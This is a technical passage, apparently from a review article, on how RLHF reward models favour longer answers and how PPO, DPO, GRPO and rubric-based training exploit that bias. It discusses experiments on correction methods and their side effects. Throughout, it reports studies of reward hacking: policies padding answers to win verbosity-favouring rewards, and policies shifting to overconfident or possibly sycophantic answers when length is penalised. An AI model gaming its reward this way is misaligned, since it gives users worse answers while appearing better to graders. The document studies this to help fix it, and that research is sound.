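increase in average length = correlation × s × (average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution)

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.35 between reward and length, and the same standard deviation of 60 tokens, best-of-16 therefore adds 0.35 × 60 × 1.77 = 37 tokens. Best-of-64 adds about 49. A reward model that scored only length would still add just 106 tokens with best-of-16, because the method can only choose among answers that the SFT model writes. The KL formula has no such limit, and halving β doubles the increase.

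Both formulas assume normal distributions and a reward that rises linearly with length. If the reward flattens after 100 tokens, as Zhao and colleagues found for one reward model, most of the growth in length should stop there. The first formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum and that answers have no length limit.

### How much of PPO's reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much PPO improved the reward among answers of similar length. They sorted answers from the SFT model and the PPO policy by length into 20-token bins, compared the average rewards within each bin, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. They call the result the non-length reward gain.

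| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length reward gain | Non-length share | Non-length share, stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from moving to longer answers. However, the SFT model averaged 100 tokens and the PPO policy 230, so few length bins contained many answers from both. A run with a stronger KL penalty allows a fairer comparison because it kept the lengths closer together, but still only 15% of its gain came from something other than length. That share was higher on Stack, perhaps partly because answers there were limited to 256 tokens. The SFT model already averaged 203 tokens on Stack, so PPO had little room to raise the reward by writing more.

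The measure counts the effects of anything added along with length as effects of length. If a longer answer scores higher because it includes a useful warning, that improvement counts as a gain from length.

These experiments also allow a rough check of the KL formula. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers added 41 tokens on WebGPT and 58 on RLCD, which implies standard deviations of about 29 and 41 tokens if lengths are normally distributed. The length-related part of the reward gain works out to roughly 0.006 per token on WebGPT and 0.02 on RLCD. With the β of 0.04 used in the experiments, the formula predicts an increase of about 130 tokens on WebGPT, which matches the actual increase, and about 800 on RLCD, where the actual increase was 35.

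The close match on WebGPT may be luck, since the reward per token comes from the same run. The RLCD prediction is far off because it is about 20 standard deviations above the SFT model's average, where neither a normal distribution nor a straight line is plausible. Training also lasted only 150 to 200 steps, and answers sampled during training were limited to 156 tokens for both datasets. The formula is therefore better for showing which quantities matter than for predicting how long answers will become in a real run.

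### PPO with a reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. The table shows each method's win rate against the SFT model, as judged by the simulated annotators, with average length in parentheses.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
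|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward with no information about quality did about as well as the learned reward models on all three datasets. Standard PPO's win rates are therefore poor evidence that its reward models learned much about quality.

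On WebGPT and RLCD, however, length-only PPO beat the other two length-based methods with shorter answers, so the annotators weren't simply choosing longer ones. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out repetitive padding, which the SFT model would be unlikely to write, so the policy has to become more descriptive to reach the target length. If so, pressure to write more can improve a terse SFT model's answers, at least up to a point.

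### Changing PPO instead of the reward model

The same researchers tried four ways to limit length during PPO. They tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards by their running average and standard deviation, subtracted a penalty for length, and excluded answers above a length threshold from the updates. The table shows average lengths in tokens. "Failed" means that PPO did not raise the reward.

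| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Tripled KL penalty | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72 |
| Long answers left out | 127 | Failed | Failed |

Every successful run still produced longer answers than the SFT model. Most also lost to standard PPO in the annotators' comparisons, by as much as 59% to 41%. The two exceptions were on WebGPT, where rescaling and leaving out long answers cut most of the added length with no significant loss.

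According to the KL formula, tripling β should cut the increase in length to a third. On WebGPT the increase shrank by more than that, from 130 tokens to 20, but on Stack it shrank only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it grew slightly. Stack's length limit may hide part of the effect. The RLCD result is further evidence that these runs did not reach the optimum the formula describes.

The length penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack. On WebGPT, nearly all of the available reward comes from writing more, so a penalty that cancels the benefit of length leaves PPO with little to optimize. Singhal and colleagues conclude that the reward models are the main source of the lengthening.

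PPO doesn't seem to have a strong tendency of its own to produce longer text. It did not lengthen answers when the harmlessness reward model favored shorter ones, and answers on Stack became shorter with the balanced reward model, which didn't favor length either.

### Length in the objectives of DPO and GRPO

Other training methods could favor length through how they sum or average over tokens. DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π/π₀), is a sum over an answer's tokens, so the sum has more terms for a longer answer.

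Suppose DPO raises the log-probability of each token in a typical answer by 0.01. An answer 100 tokens longer than another then gains 1.0 more in log-probability, so the ratio of its probability to the shorter answer's is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times what it was under the SFT model. With β = 0.1, the longer answer's implicit reward is only 0.1 higher, which corresponds to a 52.5% chance of being preferred. A very small skew in the preference labels can therefore produce a large change in the policy.

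But the sum over tokens doesn't determine whether a longer answer gets a higher or lower reward. Raising every token's log-probability by the same amount acts like a fixed reward per token, and any such reward makes the fit worse on a length-balanced dataset. If DPO fits the labels exactly, it produces the same policy as KL-penalized reinforcement learning with the corresponding reward. Any extra lengthening from the sum must therefore come from imperfect training, for example because a general shift toward the style of the chosen answers is easier to learn than what makes a particular answer good.

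Two papers from 2024 change the DPO loss to counter its tendency to lengthen answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues) adds a term for the difference in length between the two responses. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues) samples the same number of tokens from each response, so the sums over their tokens have the same number of terms.

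In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, DPO lengthened answers less than PPO did. It added 64 tokens on WebGPT, 45 on Stack and 9 on RLCD, compared with 130, 54 and 35 for PPO. The labels in all three datasets favored longer responses, so these runs can't separate the effect of DPO's sum over tokens from that of the data.

GRPO has a different quirk. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and computes an advantage for each one, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The original version then averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so every token gets a weight of

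advantage / number of tokens in the answer

If a 100-token answer and a 400-token answer are both bad, each with an advantage of −1, training pushes down each token with a weight of 0.01 in the shorter answer but only 0.0025 in the longer one. Greater length therefore reduces the per-token penalty for a bad answer, and it reduces the per-token reinforcement of a good answer by the same factor.

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so these two effects cancel out on average if the policy can't predict whether the answer it is writing will score well. A policy that can predict this may learn to write longer bad answers and shorter good ones. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removes the division by length.

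Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, because that division can magnify a length preference already in the reward. In the example at the start of this section, length alone gives the rewards a standard deviation of 0.005 × 60 = 0.3. If the answers to a prompt are otherwise equally good, dividing by 0.3 more than triples the reward for each extra token. If differences in quality raise the standard deviation to 3, the division cuts that reward to a third. Length therefore has the most influence on prompts where the answers hardly differ in quality. Similarly, Lamparth and colleagues point out that rescaling the rewards in each PPO batch effectively multiplies β by the rewards' standard deviation.

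GRPO doesn't always make answers much longer. When Lamparth and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent Skywork reward model, average length rose only from 192 to 204 tokens over 600 steps. Training capped answers at 256 tokens, which may have limited the increase.

### Longer answers without preference labels

Answers can also get longer when the reward doesn't come from preference pairs. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." A second language model, the verifier, checked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of those criteria in the rubric.

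The experiment compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger verifier agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria, and the weak one agreed on 76% to 83%. All four runs used the same GRPO settings.

| Questions | Growth in length, strong verifier | Growth in length, weak verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| Science | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |

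In the medical run with the strong verifier, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three judge models using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. This second comparison wasn't neutral about length, because the judges had instructions to mark down padding. But the lower accuracy ratings suggest that wordiness wasn't the only problem.

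The rubrics are a plausible cause because they mostly reward an answer for including things. Over training, the share of these inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. For a given prompt, length had a correlation of 0.53 with meeting the inclusion criteria and about zero with meeting the avoidance criteria.

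These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers computed them across successive stages of training, not across several answers from one model. Both length and the number of included items rose during training, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

The GRPO settings were identical across verifiers, so the reward must have contributed to the difference in length growth between them. A lenient verifier may increase the reward for extra text by giving credit for loosely related statements. But all the runs also grew in length, and because they all used GRPO and similar rubrics, we can't tell how much of that shared growth came from the optimizer and how much from the rubrics. Training with the same rubrics and a different optimizer would help separate the two, as would giving more weight to criteria that penalize unwanted content.

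Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and propose the second of these experiments. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) interprets the result causally, saying that rubrics that reward inclusion led the policy to exploit verbosity.

### A correction that works only on pooled data

Optimization can also undo a correction that had looked successful. Lamparth and colleagues tested a method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). The method fits a smooth curve to reward and length across responses to many prompts, then subtracts the curve from every score. It had cut the average size of five reward models' pooled correlations on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037.

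The correction did not consistently shrink the correlations within prompts. On AlpacaEval, the corrected correlations were negative for all four of the newer reward models, and for three of them they were larger in magnitude than before. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, they were positive and larger than before for all four models.

Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on length among answers to the same prompt, but are higher on prompts that call for long answers. Across all prompts, reward might then rise by 0.002 per token. Subtracting 0.002 per token from the reward would remove the overall correlation between reward and length, but it would also penalize an answer by 0.2 for being 100 tokens longer than another answer to the same prompt. Best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, so it would then favor short ones.

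In best-of-N tests on AlpacaEval, the correction lowered the length-controlled win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others. On GSM8K, it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one of the models.

A correction estimated from long and short answers to the same prompt did better. This correction, from *One Bias After Another*, removes a length direction from the reward model's activations. It moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improved the selected answers for four of them. Some of the researchers who ran this test also developed the correction, so an independent test would be useful.

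### A length penalty with side effects

The GRPO experiment also included runs with a penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues trained four policies at each setting and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, where a policy had to answer a factual question and state how confident it was.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
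|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the larger penalty, answers were 34 tokens shorter than with no penalty, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, as the chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. The smaller penalty also made answers significantly shorter, but its effects on confidence and accuracy were not statistically significant.

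The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another. They suggest the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to favor confident answers anyway. But they did not measure how this reward model scored confidence.

The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, with 15 coming from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The penalty clearly had a harmful side effect, but the evidence that the policy learned to exploit confidence is weaker. The researchers also didn't check whether the policies refused to answer more often, which would have lowered their accuracy.

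A length penalty could also favor sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues separately analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit users who were at fault in a dispute, and found that responses siding with the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others. But the GRPO runs showed no significant change in how often a policy abandoned its answer when a user questioned it.

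### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a fix

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. This check can show that the correction removed the link between length and reward in those responses, but it can't guarantee that a policy trained with the model will improve, because the policy generates new responses in which length may be correlated with different features.

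Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 0.3 for each standard deviation of length, and a correction removes exactly this bonus. With β = 0.1, the KL formula implies that the optimized policy's average length will fall by three standard deviations compared with a policy trained on the uncorrected reward. The effect on useful detail depends on the SFT model:

- If one SFT model's longer answers tend to contain more useful detail, with a correlation of 0.3, the correction lowers useful detail by 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 0.9 standard deviations.
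- If another SFT model tends to pad its longer answers, with a correlation of −0.3, the same correction raises useful detail by 0.9 standard deviations.

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in both cases, so the test scores are too. The developer therefore cannot use those scores to predict which outcome will occur.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They construct four SFT models for which the same correction has different effects. In the first case, the policy simply improves. In the second, it improves overall but also picks up more of another undesirable feature. In the third, such a feature grows and the policy doesn't improve. In the fourth, the policy gets worse without any such feature growing. The test results are identical in all four cases, even if the test set includes a perfect measure of each response's quality. Adding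 more responses or more kinds of bias to the test set doesn't solve the problem.

Accuracy on a fixed test set also stays the same when the rewards are rescaled, even though rescaling them changes the best policy in the same way as changing β.

To distinguish the four outcomes, a developer has to optimize against the reward model with and without the correction, then compare the resulting answers. The developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model, and measures of other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different SFT models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. Best-of-N is enough for this check, without a full training run.

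A review of 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training found none that had been shown to improve a policy's answers in every setting tested without increasing other undesirable features. For five methods, answer quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve improved answer quality, but the studies didn't report whether other undesirable features had grown. Studies of the remaining 13 didn't measure how the correction changed the quality of a policy's answers.

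Test sets still help predict which reward models will work well. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, then optimized a policy against each one. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' performance under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of very different quality.
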